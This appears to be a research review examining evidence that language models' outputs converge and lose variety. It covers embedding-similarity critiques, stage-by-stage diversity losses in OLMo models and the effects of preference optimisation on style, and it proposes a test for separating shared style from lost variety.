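Suppose an embedding had one number for time, one for rivers and one for theft. (The numbers in a real embedding rarely have such clear meanings.) "Time is a river" might be (1.5, 1, 0) and "time is a thief" (1.5, 0, 1). Their similarity would be 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69, because both are about time.

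Now suppose both answers also say that no moment can be kept, and this contributes 1.3 to each embedding in a fourth dimension. The similarity rises to 3.94 / 4.94, or 0.80, although the two images differ as much as before. So a high score can mean that the answers differ little, or that they have a lot in common alongside their differences.

An average similarity score can also hide how many different images the answers use. Suppose two answers with the same image score 0.85 and two with different images score 0.70. If 80% of the answers used a river and 20% used a thief, 68% of pairs would match and the average would be about 0.80. A set containing only river metaphors would have the same average if their wording varied enough for every pair to score 0.80.

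A low score isn't always a good sign either. One of the smallest models that Jiang and colleagues tested, with half a billion parameters, scored above 0.8 on only 20% of prompts, while the large commercial model qwen-max did so on 92%. But very small models are more likely to give off-topic answers, which lowers similarity without adding useful variety.

### How similar are two different ideas?

Jiang and colleagues gave one reference point for their scores. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Critics who reanalysed the data in September 2026 objected that this baseline was too low. They examined Jiang and colleagues' data for 43 of the models and found that answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice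 as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more alike than that, whoever wrote them.

The critics therefore looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. They had a language model sort 100 answers to each of 15 prompts by their main idea. As a check, they used clustering programs to group the embeddings of answers to 50 prompts. The table compares these pairs with the ones Jiang and colleagues reported.

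| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model, any ideas | not reported | 81% | 61% |

Much of a similarity score of 0.8 therefore comes from both outputs answering the same question. But pairs in the bottom row still exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains.

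It's hard to say how much of this remaining gap reflects repeated ideas. The bottom row compares only answers from the same model, while most of the pairs with different ideas must have come from two different models, so a model's favourite phrases would widen the gap even if its ideas varied. The bottom row also comes from a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and its source chart appears to show averages for each prompt rather than individual pairs.

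On the other hand, the critics' sorting may make different ideas look more similar than they are. If a program splits one idea into two, it counts some pairs that share an idea as having different ideas, which raises the similarity scores for "different ideas".

A single similarity threshold is a poor test for either side. Among the 15 prompts, the typical similarity between two answers with different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, so a threshold of 0.8 is demanding for some prompts and almost meaningless for others. Similarity also only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the pair with the shared idea scores higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

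Some of the prompts also leave little room for variety. One asks for another way to say "fingers crossed that everything goes well". Jiang and colleagues asked three people how many reasonable answers each prompt had, and 19% of the replies were fewer than three. But this can't explain all of the similarity. Prompts that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers still had an average similarity score of 0.800 across 42 models, compared with 0.837 for the rest. If the models' answers had varied as much as those prompts allowed, the gap would probably have been larger.

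Another of their measures has a similar problem with its reference point. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked out the 50 most alike, and found that these came from about eight models on average. If every model's answers were distinct from the others', all 50 would come from one model. The critics calculated that if the models were interchangeable, each would have a 12.5% chance of being absent from the 50, so about 22 would appear. Eight is closer to the figure for distinct models than to the figure for interchangeable ones, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 people.

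In an October 2026 version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues describe their random pairs as a guide to the scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". The two sides now seem to agree on this point.

### "Time is a river"

The strongest evidence of repetition comes from a single prompt and doesn't depend on embeddings. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the models mostly chose a river, as they did in Jain and colleagues' study. According to the text the critics quote, the answers "form just two primary clusters", about rivers and weavers.

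To check this, the critics had a language model record what each answer compared time to, using 2,150 of the original answers and 750 from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An independent check of 100 answers from each set looked at whether a river was present, and its results matched the model's for 98 of the original answers and all 100 of the newer ones. An answer that made several comparisons can count in more than one row of the table.

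| Time compared to | Original answers | Newer answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| A sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

One image dominates, and many others are uncommon. The critics are right that the answers don't form two clusters, but their description doesn't make the models look more varied. In the newer set, 132 answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images appeared only in these lists. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river, and two of these answers picked at random would share an image about 73% of the time.

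The idea of two clusters came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, which leaves out most of their dimensions. For the original answers that the critics could examine, such a plot captured only 18% to 19% of the variation. The October 2026 version uses the more cautious phrase "two visually prominent regions" for the plot, but still describes a "dichotomy" between river and weaver elsewhere.

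Metaphors for time are also unusually repetitive. The critics asked the newer models for metaphors about 12 subjects and had a language model sort a sample of the answers by main idea. The most common idea accounted for 72% of the answers about change and 68% of those about time, but only 24% of those about hope and 23% of those about nature. Judging models only by their metaphors for time would underestimate their variety on most of these subjects.

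However, the problem seems to persist in the newer models. Across the 12 subjects, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models.

The two sides also disagree about remedies. In the text that the critics quote, Jiang and colleagues called for solutions "at the model training level", partly because answers remained similar under a sampling method called min-p. The critics replied that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about others, and that asking for original metaphors did raise the measured variety. Rewording a prompt without asking for originality has less effect. When Jiang and colleagues paraphrased 30 of their prompts, answers to different wordings had an average similarity of 0.781, compared with 0.821 for answers to the same wording. In the October version of their paper,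 they describe changes to sampling as an important part of the solution, alongside changes to training.

### Would people be more varied?

People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. A model that keeps choosing this image may have lost the alternatives, or it may be copying people who would usually choose it too. Researchers can't tell which from the models' answers alone, however many they collect.

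Skobelev and colleagues' collision ratio is the models' chance of a match divided by people's. It shows how much the answer depends on the missing human figure. The table uses 73% as the models' chance and assumes, for simplicity, that people who don't choose a river all choose different things from one another.

| Share of people who choose a river | Chance that two people match | Collision ratio |
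|---|---|---|
| 85% | 72% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 36% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 16% | 4.6 |

In the top row the models have lost no variety, while in the bottom row they have less than a quarter as many effective choices as people. Most of the models ran with top-p at 0.9, which can exclude rare images, so even a model that had learned the human proportions exactly might score above 1 in these experiments.

The similarity scores lack a matched human baseline, which means texts by different people answering the same prompts under the same instructions as the models. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, but these were ratings of the models' answers. The critics asked crowd workers to answer three prompts, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A credible baseline now needs some proof that people wrote the answers, such as supervised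 writing or texts from before ChatGPT.

The right baseline for one model's 50 answers to a prompt is one answer each from 50 different people, because a model that copied a mixture of writers would in effect draw a new writer for each answer.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes a small human baseline, with about three people answering each prompt. Averaged over several languages, the similarity between two people's answers was 65.7 on a scale where 100 is the maximum. Of the 253 pairs among 23 models, 245 scored higher. When the researchers grouped the models by family, even the least similar combination scored 71.7.

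This is the best evidence here that models repeat one another more than people do. If each model had reproduced the variety of those people, two models' answers should have been about as similar as two people's. But the gap doesn't show how much variety the models lost. The score would rise if every model restated the question or made the same standard points, even if the rest of each answer varied as much as people's answers do. The 65.7 figure also isn't directly comparable with the critics' figure of 0.70 for different ideas, because the prompts and languages were different.

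People converge on obvious answers too. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with models on word association and sentence completion. On both sentence-completion tasks, people spread their words more evenly over their vocabulary than any of the models did. They were only average on concentration, the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same. They used a broad vocabulary but often had the same associations. A river could be a similar case, with most people choosing it and the rest choosing many other things.

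Even a human baseline wouldn't show whether training caused a loss of variety. Jiang and colleagues tested assistants and other models tuned to follow instructions, but left base models to future work and had no access to most companies' training demonstrations. Their scores therefore can't show that the tuned models' outputs are less varied than the base models' outputs or the demonstrations.

### Can these scores detect a shared voice?

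These embeddings seem to hardly register style. In the critics' figures for answers to different prompts, two answers by the same model had a median similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for two answers by different models. If the embeddings captured each model's own voice, the first figure should be clearly higher. Sun and colleagues' classifier could easily detect such differences between assistants, but they have almost no effect on this measure.

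A voice common to all the models would raise both figures equally, so it wouldn't show up in the gap between them. But it would add only about 0.11 to each, even if it accounted for all the similarity between answers to different prompts.

Style may affect similarity scores more when two answers have the same subject. The critics point out that their score of about 0.70 for different ideas comes entirely from models' answers, so it could partly reflect phrasing that models share and people don't. Measuring that effect would require human answers to the same prompts.

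The scores therefore can't show whether a reader is right that assistants share a style. The answers about the kettle and the mortgage would probably score close to 0.1, however similar their openings, bold labels and closing offers were. A limerick and a solemn paragraph could score much higher if both compared time to a river, though no reader would say they sounded alike.

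## How much variety is lost when a model is trained into an assistant?

The companies behind the leading assistants don't release the base models they started from, so outsiders can't compare the two. Researchers use open models instead, because some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training.

In an early study from 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among several answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts. The second loss is closer to what users complain about, since they mostly see answers to different prompts. The researchers compared the RLHF model with one that had already been through SFT, so they couldn't show how much variety SFT itself had removed.

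Any figure for lost variety depends on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant can lose most of its base model's variety and still vary exactly as much as the demonstrations it was trained on.

### OLMo 3, stage by stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, all descended from one base model. The Think versions write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct versions answer directly. The developers trained both lines with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For a third line, RL-Zero, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

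The researchers used 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing, and drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think models, they measured only the final answers, not the reasoning. They calculated semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

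| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Temperature explains little of this. The base model's semantic diversity was only modestly higher at its recommended settings (temperature 1, top-p 0.7).

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On questions about contested subjects, the final Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37 points.

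RL-Zero's 93% partly reflects how little those models changed. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. But one RL-Zero model that trained for longer on code solved about 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with under 20% for the base model. Its answers also varied more than the base model's. So a model can get much better at a task without losing variety on it.

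### Narrowing, or copying a narrow source?

Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million demonstrations used for Think's supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The base model had learned from trillions of tokens of text from many sources. A model that switched from imitating those sources to imitating two models would lose a great deal of variety, even if it imitated both perfectly.

The base model's semantic diversity averaged 0.32, and Think's was about 0.12 after SFT, a drop of about 62%. The study doesn't measure the diversity of the teachers' own answers to the same prompts, so it's unclear how much of this drop Think learned from them. If their answers also scored 0.12, Think reproduced all the variety in its demonstrations, but if they scored 0.20, SFT left Think with 40% less variety than its teachers.

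The Instruct line gives some evidence that the effect of SFT on diversity depends on the training data. Its SFT began from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and used another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. This restored 40% of the lost diversity on the median task. If learning to predict demonstrations always made a model narrower, a second round should have narrowed it further. However, the new examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning, and Karouzos and colleagues note that retraining an already narrowed model may have effects of its own.

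They also favour the copying explanation for Think, and advise developers who value variety not to rely on only one or two teachers. A user wouldn't notice whether a model had faithfully copied a narrow source or lost variety while copying a broad one. The difference matters to a developer, because copying the same demonstrations more faithfully can't add variety that they lacked.

Instruct lost 23 points at DPO, and copying can't explain that loss because DPO doesn't train a model to reproduce a set of answers. The two lines ended with similar diversity, so the researchers suggest that broader demonstrations may delay the loss without preventing it. Two lines are limited evidence for this, especially since Instruct was derived from Think.

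To test whether reasoning first caused Think's loss of variety by making its answers more alike, the researchers made the Think models answer with an empty reasoning section. They report that variety didn't recover on any task. Their own scores support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also roughly doubled on summaries of two sets of news articles. The summaries became much worse, however, so some of the recovered variety probably came from errors.

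### Wording, content and lost mistakes

On story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By a related measure, 16 stories from the base model contained as much variety as about seven entirely different stories, while 16 from Think contained only as much as 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied words to say much the same thing.

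Some of the rise in lexical diversity to 0.80 probably comes from less repetition within stories. The measure counts distinct words and phrases across all 16 stories together, adjusted for length, so it doesn't separate variety within a story from variety between stories. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and a set of repetitive stories would score poorly even if each repeated something different. The base model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.36 when the researchers sampled it at a temperature of 1.

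Some of the fall in semantic diversity may be an improvement, because a base model doesn't reliably do what a prompt asks, and stories that wander off the subject make a set look more diverse. The judge model rated Think's stories better than the base model's 97% of the time. A third measure, which estimates how far the answers contradict one another, barely fell, from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for Think. That suggests the plots still differed, although the program compares stories sentence by sentence in order, which is a crude way to compare plots.

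For six tasks whose answers a program can check, the researchers distinguished diversity lost because the model made fewer mistakes from diversity lost among correct answers. They measured diversity across all 16 answers and again across only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. Its last column shows the drop in diversity among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

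| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Correct only, base | Correct only, Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format rules (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
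| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, the base model's answers varied mainly because most of them were wrong. On IFEval, nearly all of the lost variety was among answers that followed the instructions. The paper's text gives lower shares of lost variety among correct answers than these published scores imply, including 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, but IFEval still has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest.

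The comparison may understate how much variety was lost. The base model got 18% of its HumanEval answers right and the Instruct model got 81%, so the base model's correct answers came mostly from easier problems, which may allow fewer different solutions.

This separation is not possible for advice, explanations or stories, because no program can mark them right or wrong. These are also the kinds of writing in which people complain about sameness.

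### The same question in OLMo 2

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng found a similar decline in an older model, OLMo 2, for *I've Seen How This Goes*. They drew ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and had a separate base model read them one after another. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones help it predict the later ones. The score is

diversity = coherence × surprise at the last answer, given the other nine

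Surprise is measured in bits per byte and averaged over different orders of the answers. Coherence is low for answers that are implausible even on their own, so gibberish doesn't count as diverse. The table gives the average score after each stage for 150 everyday requests and for 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of how many distinct answers a model gives.

| Stage | Everyday requests | NoveltyBench |
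|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The final model scored 42% lower than the base model for variety on everyday requests and 37% lower on NoveltyBench. In both cases, most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing to it.

This score can register style better than embeddings. If nine answers open with the same phrase, the reading model will assign that phrase a higher probability in the tenth, which lowers the score. However, the score also falls when each answer is easy to predict on its own, as plain, conventional prose tends to be, even if the ten answers say different things. The researchers also capped answers at 100 tokens and trimmed them to equal lengths, so they measured mostly openings, where an assistant's habits may be strongest.

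The comparison is again with the base model, which may have been too varied to begin with. Cao and colleagues found that base models sampled at a temperature of 1 produce less predictable text than people do, so part of the drop could have brought OLMo 2 closer to human variety. The coherence term should remove some of that excess, but nobody has checked these scores against people's answers to the same prompts.

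### How preferences narrow a model

SFT has the demonstrators' own distribution as its target, so with enough data it should approach their variety. Preference optimisation has a different target, which can be narrower than anything the model started with. In its standard form, it looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The reference is usually the model after SFT, and β sets how strongly training holds the new model to it. The best possible solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

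p_ref(y | x) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model uses two styles equally often and raters prefer the first 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the difference in reward is the logarithm of 55/45, or 0.2. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training makes the first style 7.4 times as likely as the second. A slight preference among raters therefore raises the first style's share of answers from 50% to 88%, even though nothing went wrong in the training.

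Typicality bias narrows a model even when raters consider two answers equally good. It is a tendency to prefer text that seems familiar, and Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a cause of lost variety. One can represent it by adding a term to the reward:

reward = quality + α × log p_ref(y | x)

Here α is the strength of the bias, and the reference model's probability stands in for how typical an answer is. Putting this reward into the solution gives probabilities proportional to

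p_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

Among answers of equal quality, training therefore raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α equals β, it squares them, just as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of single tokens. But training applies the change to whole answers and builds it into the model, so it remains when someone samples at a temperature of 1.

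Even a weak bias is enough to reduce variety. With α and β both at 0.1, raters would choose the more typical of two answers just 52.5% of the time when it was 2.7 times as typical as the other. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, because they would only measure it more precisely.

Khoriaty and colleagues predicted that DPO would reduce OLMo 2's variety because its preference data would contain a bias toward typical text. Average variety scores did fall, but raters' ordinary preferences would also have lowered them, so the drop doesn't show that typicality bias was the cause. GPT judged some of the comparisons in the preference data for OLMo 3's Instruct line, so any bias in those comparisons could come from the judge model. DPO also increased variety on GSM8K, which shows that other effects can outweigh the bias.

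### From many personas to one

An assistant's variety can also be compared with that of text written by people, rather than with the base model's. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as a mixture of personas, where a persona is a writer in a particular state of mind. A short conversation fits many kinds of speaker, so a base model's continuations should vary as much as those people's would. Developers want an assistant to have a consistent voice, so training gives one persona nearly all the weight, whatever the conversation. This removes the differences between writers, although the remaining persona can still express itself in different ways.

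To test the idea, the researchers had seven base models and the tuned version of each write a human speaker's next message in conversations from five collections. If a model matched people well, their messages would be about as predictable to it as its own. This was nearly true of the base models, but for the tuned models, people's messages were much less predictable than their own, which were very predictable.

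A second test, called MAUVE, groups human and model messages by their embeddings and checks whether both sets fill the groups in the same proportions. A score of 1 would mean the two sets are indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and on two collections of people's chats with AI, while the tuned models scored substantially lower. A score can fall because a model's average message has moved away from people's, because its messages have become less varied, or both.

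The clearest evidence of narrowing came from sampling eight messages from each model for the same point in a Reddit conversation. In every pair of base and tuned models, the tuned model's messages were more alike in both wording and meaning. The comparison is with the base model rather than with people because each conversation contains only one real next message.

Some of the differences were shifts in behaviour. In conversations about planning a trip, people expressed 0.9 preferences per message on average, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models 2.8 to 6.6. One conversation opened with an assistant asking how the traveller was. The person and the base model both said they were fine and thanked it, while the tuned model said it was fine and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Such replies could vary a good deal and still all sound wrong for the same reason.

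The task was harder for the tuned models, because developers train them to answer users and here they had to imitate users. The results also varied. In one collection, the tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B matched people's mix of conversational moves, such as asking and informing, better than its base version did.

Kang and colleagues also had a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose among them. The chosen messages scored almost the same on MAUVE as the base models' messages and were nearly as varied. A tuned model can therefore choose from varied writing without making it uniform, even if its own writing is less varied.

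### Does style narrow as well as content?

Most of the measures so far concern meaning, or mix it with wording. To isolate style, *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked them to improve or rewrite each one. The stories came from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories, and averaged 244 words. Each rewrite stayed close to its original in content, so the models could have kept most of the stylistic differences between the writers.

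GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all changed the stories in the same direction on all 13 stylistic markers. When asked to improve the stories, they used about 31% fewer contractions and 67% more commas, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The average size of the change across markers was 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Asking a model to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

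The rewrites also became more alike. When van Nuenen plotted the texts by features such as word length and patterns of letters, the originals spread widely, while each model's rewrites clustered tightly. Of 58 stylistic features, 78% varied less in Claude's rewrites, with a median reduction in variance of 26%. *Narrative Flattening* reported a similar loss for stories. The average distance of Claude's rewrites from their centre fell by only 9%, partly because some features became more varied.

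With these figures, the earlier formula for the similarity of two texts gives a rough comparison of the shared shift and the lost variety. If the originals' average is the reader's norm and their variance on each marker is 1, a shift of 1.29 on every marker, with no loss of variety, would raise the similarity between texts from 0 to 0.62. Adding the 9% fall in distance, which reduces the variance by about 17%, brings the similarity to 0.67. Even a 26% reduction in variance on every marker would bring it only to 0.69. The estimate is crude because the markers overlap and the 9% comes from a longer list of features. Still, in these rewrites the shared shift seems to matter far more than the lost variety.

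Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its original by finding the most similar of the 300 source texts. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. But these low rates are weak evidence that the models erased differences between the writers. A model that shifted every story by the same large amount would often fail this test even if it kept all those differences, because each rewrite might be more similar to another writer's original. Subtracting the average shift before matching would have been fairer.

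The stories also help explain how the wording of each text can become more varied while the texts grow more alike. The models replaced people's repeated words with a wider vocabulary in nearly every story, and one measure of vocabulary diversity within a story rose by 53%. Van Nuenen also reports that contractions fell sharply in the oral histories but rose slightly in stories that were already formal, which would bring the two kinds of writing closer together.

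The study can't show which stage of training caused any of this, or whether readers would notice it. It also has no human editors for comparison. A good copy editor asked to improve 300 strangers' stories would correct spelling, break up run-on sentences and remove some repetition, which would probably make the stories more alike.

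## How can one tell shared style from lost variety, and what would change each?

The best way to separate shared style from lost variety would be to compare an assistant with the people who wrote its demonstrations, but none of the studies so far did this. A company that still employs those people could do it with only 1,200 short answers. Outsiders could run a rougher version on an open model, with writers who follow published guidelines such as OpenAssistant's.

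### The test, step by step

1. Choose 30 prompts typical of what users ask. Have 20 demonstrators answer all of them under the guidelines they followed when they wrote the training data.
2. Have 20 other people answer the same prompts without any guidelines. These general writers stand in for the reader's norm.
3. Draw 20 answers to each prompt from the model at a temperature of 1, with top-p switched off and a fresh chat each time.
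4. Match the answers for length.
5. Measure features of style that don't depend on the subject, from a list drawn up before anyone has read the answers.
6. For each prompt and feature, calculate the average and the variance of each group's 20 answers. Then average the results over the 30 prompts.

A faithful copy of the training data reflects each writer in proportion to how much they wrote, so if one demonstrator wrote a tenth of the data, that person's answers should get a tenth of the weight.

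Measuring the spread within each prompt excludes differences between subjects. Each answer also has to remain a separate text, because joining a model's answers would average away any different voices it has. Pooled answers from 15 models could look varied even if each model always wrote the same way. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), the reanalysis of Jiang and colleagues' data, illustrates this problem with two forests of 50 tree species each. Every plot contains all 50 species in one forest but only a single species in the other, yet a count across the whole forest is 50 in both cases.

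Shorter texts give noisier measurements. If a writer uses semicolons at random, averaging 4 per 1,000 words, the variance of the measured rate is twice as high across 250-word answers as across 500-word answers. A model that wrote longer answers than the demonstrators would therefore seem less varied, even with identical habits. One solution is to measure such rates on 200 words from each answer, and to record the total length, opening and closing from the whole text. *Narrative Flattening* used a statistical correction for length. It also reported how far the models' stories were from human style separately from how much the stories varied, so its design is close to this one, although its human texts were fiction rather than demonstrations.

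### Which features to measure

Suitable features include sentence length, contractions, punctuation, headings and the type of opening. A tester can add a style embedding, produced by a program trained to place texts by the same author close together even when their subjects differ. Several such programs exist, and *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a study of people editing AI drafts, used the one that best recognised its participants from texts written without AI. This is a sensible rule because a program that can't distinguish the human writers can't show whether a model has lost the differences between them.

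Models can appear more or less diverse than people depending on which features and human texts a study uses. *SlopBench* (2026) counts a small set of surface signs of AI writing in repeated answers to the same task, and found every model more diverse than its human reference. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four GPT models with 240 people of different educational and language backgrounds, and found greater lexical diversity in the models' texts. But it measured the variety of words within each text, so a model that used the same wide vocabulary in every answer would score highly despite having no spread between answers.

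A model can also match its writers on how often each feature appears but not on how often features appear together. In the earlier example of writers A and B, the faithful mixture and the model that blended the two writers at every choice both open 58% of answers with "Sure" and format 56% of answers as lists. But the correlation between the two habits is 0.47 in the mixture and zero in the blend. The tester should therefore compare correlations between features as well, or a model that had merged its writers into one could be mistaken for a faithful copy.

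### Reading the result

The results below are invented. They are for a single feature, a formality score, with each group's standard deviation in brackets after its average.

| Outcome | General writers | Demonstrators | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared style only | 50 (10) | 70 (10) | 70 (10) |
| Narrowing | 50 (10) | 70 (10) | 70 (5) |
| Narrow source | 50 (10) | 70 (5) | 70 (5) |
| Mixed | 50 (10) | 70 (7) | 80 (4) |

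With shared style only, the model varies as much as its demonstrators, who vary as much as other writers, but their writing is all more formal than ordinary prose. With narrowing, the demonstrators differed from one another, but the model has lost half of that spread. With a narrow source, the model varies far less than general writers do, but it has kept all the variety in its demonstrations. The average is 70 in all three cases, so a user could not tell them apart from one answer.

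Real models are probably mixed. In the last row, the model's standard deviation is 40% of the general writers'. Part of this drop comes from the demonstrators, whose standard deviation is 70% of the general writers'. The rest comes from training, which left the model with 57% of the demonstrators' standard deviation. The model's average is also ten points above the demonstrators', which faithful copying can't explain. Preference optimisation might explain it, and repeating the test on a copy of the model saved after SFT would show whether it does.

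If other models wrote the demonstrations, one can sample those models instead of human demonstrators. For OLMo 3's Think line, sampling QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on the same prompts would show how much of the 62% loss of diversity during SFT came from those two teachers.

Twenty demonstrators are enough to detect a large loss of variety on a single feature, but not a small one. If stable differences between writers make up half of the variance, as in the worked example of shared style, the estimate of the demonstrators' variance on one feature would have a standard error of about 17%, compared with 6% for the model's. Nearly all of the 17% comes from having only 20 writers, so adding prompts would hardly help. One feature would reveal the halved standard deviation in the table but could easily miss the 27% fall in variance that *Narrative Flattening* reported. Ten independent features together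 would make a fall of that size clear.

Another check needs no formula. Milička and colleagues compared the models' shifts with the differences between two halves of the same human texts. A tester could similarly split the demonstrators into two random groups of ten, repeatedly, and count how often the groups' variances differ by at least as much as the model's variance differs from the demonstrators'.

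### What can spoil the test

A low temperature makes a faithful model look as if it has lost variety. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which halves the variance of a normal distribution. If it acted directly on the formality score, it would cut a standard deviation of 10 to about 7, but it acts on tokens, and its effect on any one feature is hard to predict. A separate run at the product's usual settings is worthwhile because those settings affect what users read.

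If people secretly use a model to write their answers, the measured loss of variety can be too small or too large. Suppose 30% of the demonstrators' answers in the narrowing row came from the model under test. The demonstrators' standard deviation would appear to be 8.8 instead of 10, which would hide part of the loss. If those answers came instead from another assistant that was equally uniform but 20 points less formal, the standard deviation would appear to be 12.7, and the loss would look larger than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to collect human answers from crowd workers. Supervised writing sessions would avoid it.

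Choosing features after seeing the data is an easier mistake to make. If someone tests 60 features and none truly differs, about three will still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and a person looking for narrowing could report only those three. Baumler and colleagues guarded against this by registering their hypotheses in advance.

### Would readers hear one writer or several?

The measurements can't show whether texts sound uniform to people, so they also need an experiment with readers. Each reader sees a set of ten texts and says whether one writer or several wrote them. Some sets contain one answer from each of ten demonstrators, and others contain ten answers from one model, ideally a model whose spread matched the demonstrators' in the first test. Sets by a single demonstrator and sets by ten general writers show how readers respond when the answer ought to be obvious.

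The ten texts should answer ten different prompts, because most users see an assistant's writing across different prompts. They should also be short. Reif and colleagues found that people who study model outputs often sample five to ten to get a feel for them, but are overwhelmed by the resulting block of text.

The percentages below, also invented, are the share of sets that readers attribute to one writer.

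| Who wrote the ten texts | Supports the perceptual explanation | Refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstrator | 80% | 80% |
| One model | 75% | 75% |
| Ten demonstrators | 70% | 25% |
| Ten general writers | 20% | 20% |

If readers attribute the ten demonstrators' texts to one person nearly as often as they do the model's, then a shared style is enough to create the impression of one voice, without any loss of variety. If readers can easily tell that several people wrote the demonstrators' texts but hear one voice in the model's, the shared-style explanation fails for that model. If that model had passed the first test, the measured features must have missed something that readers notice.

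A result in between, such as 45%, would mean that shared style accounts for part of the effect. With 400 independent judgments of each kind, the measured difference between the demonstrators and the model would be accurate to within about six percentage points, so the experimenters could decide in advance how small a gap to count as no gap.

A second round could test the cause directly by removing the demonstrators' shared habits, such as bold labels and friendly openings, from the same texts. If those habits had been hiding the differences between writers, readers should more often judge that several people wrote the texts.

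### Matching the remedy to the cause

Hiring more demonstrators is an obvious remedy for a uniform voice, and it does almost nothing about a style they all share. If K demonstrators write equal amounts, the expected similarity of two texts in the worked example becomes

(|s|² + σw² / K) / (|s|² + σw² + σe²)

If |s|² is 9 and both variances are 1, the similarity is 0.83 with ten demonstrators and 0.82 with a thousand. If new guidelines halved the length of the shared shift, the similarity with the same ten demonstrators would fall to 0.55.

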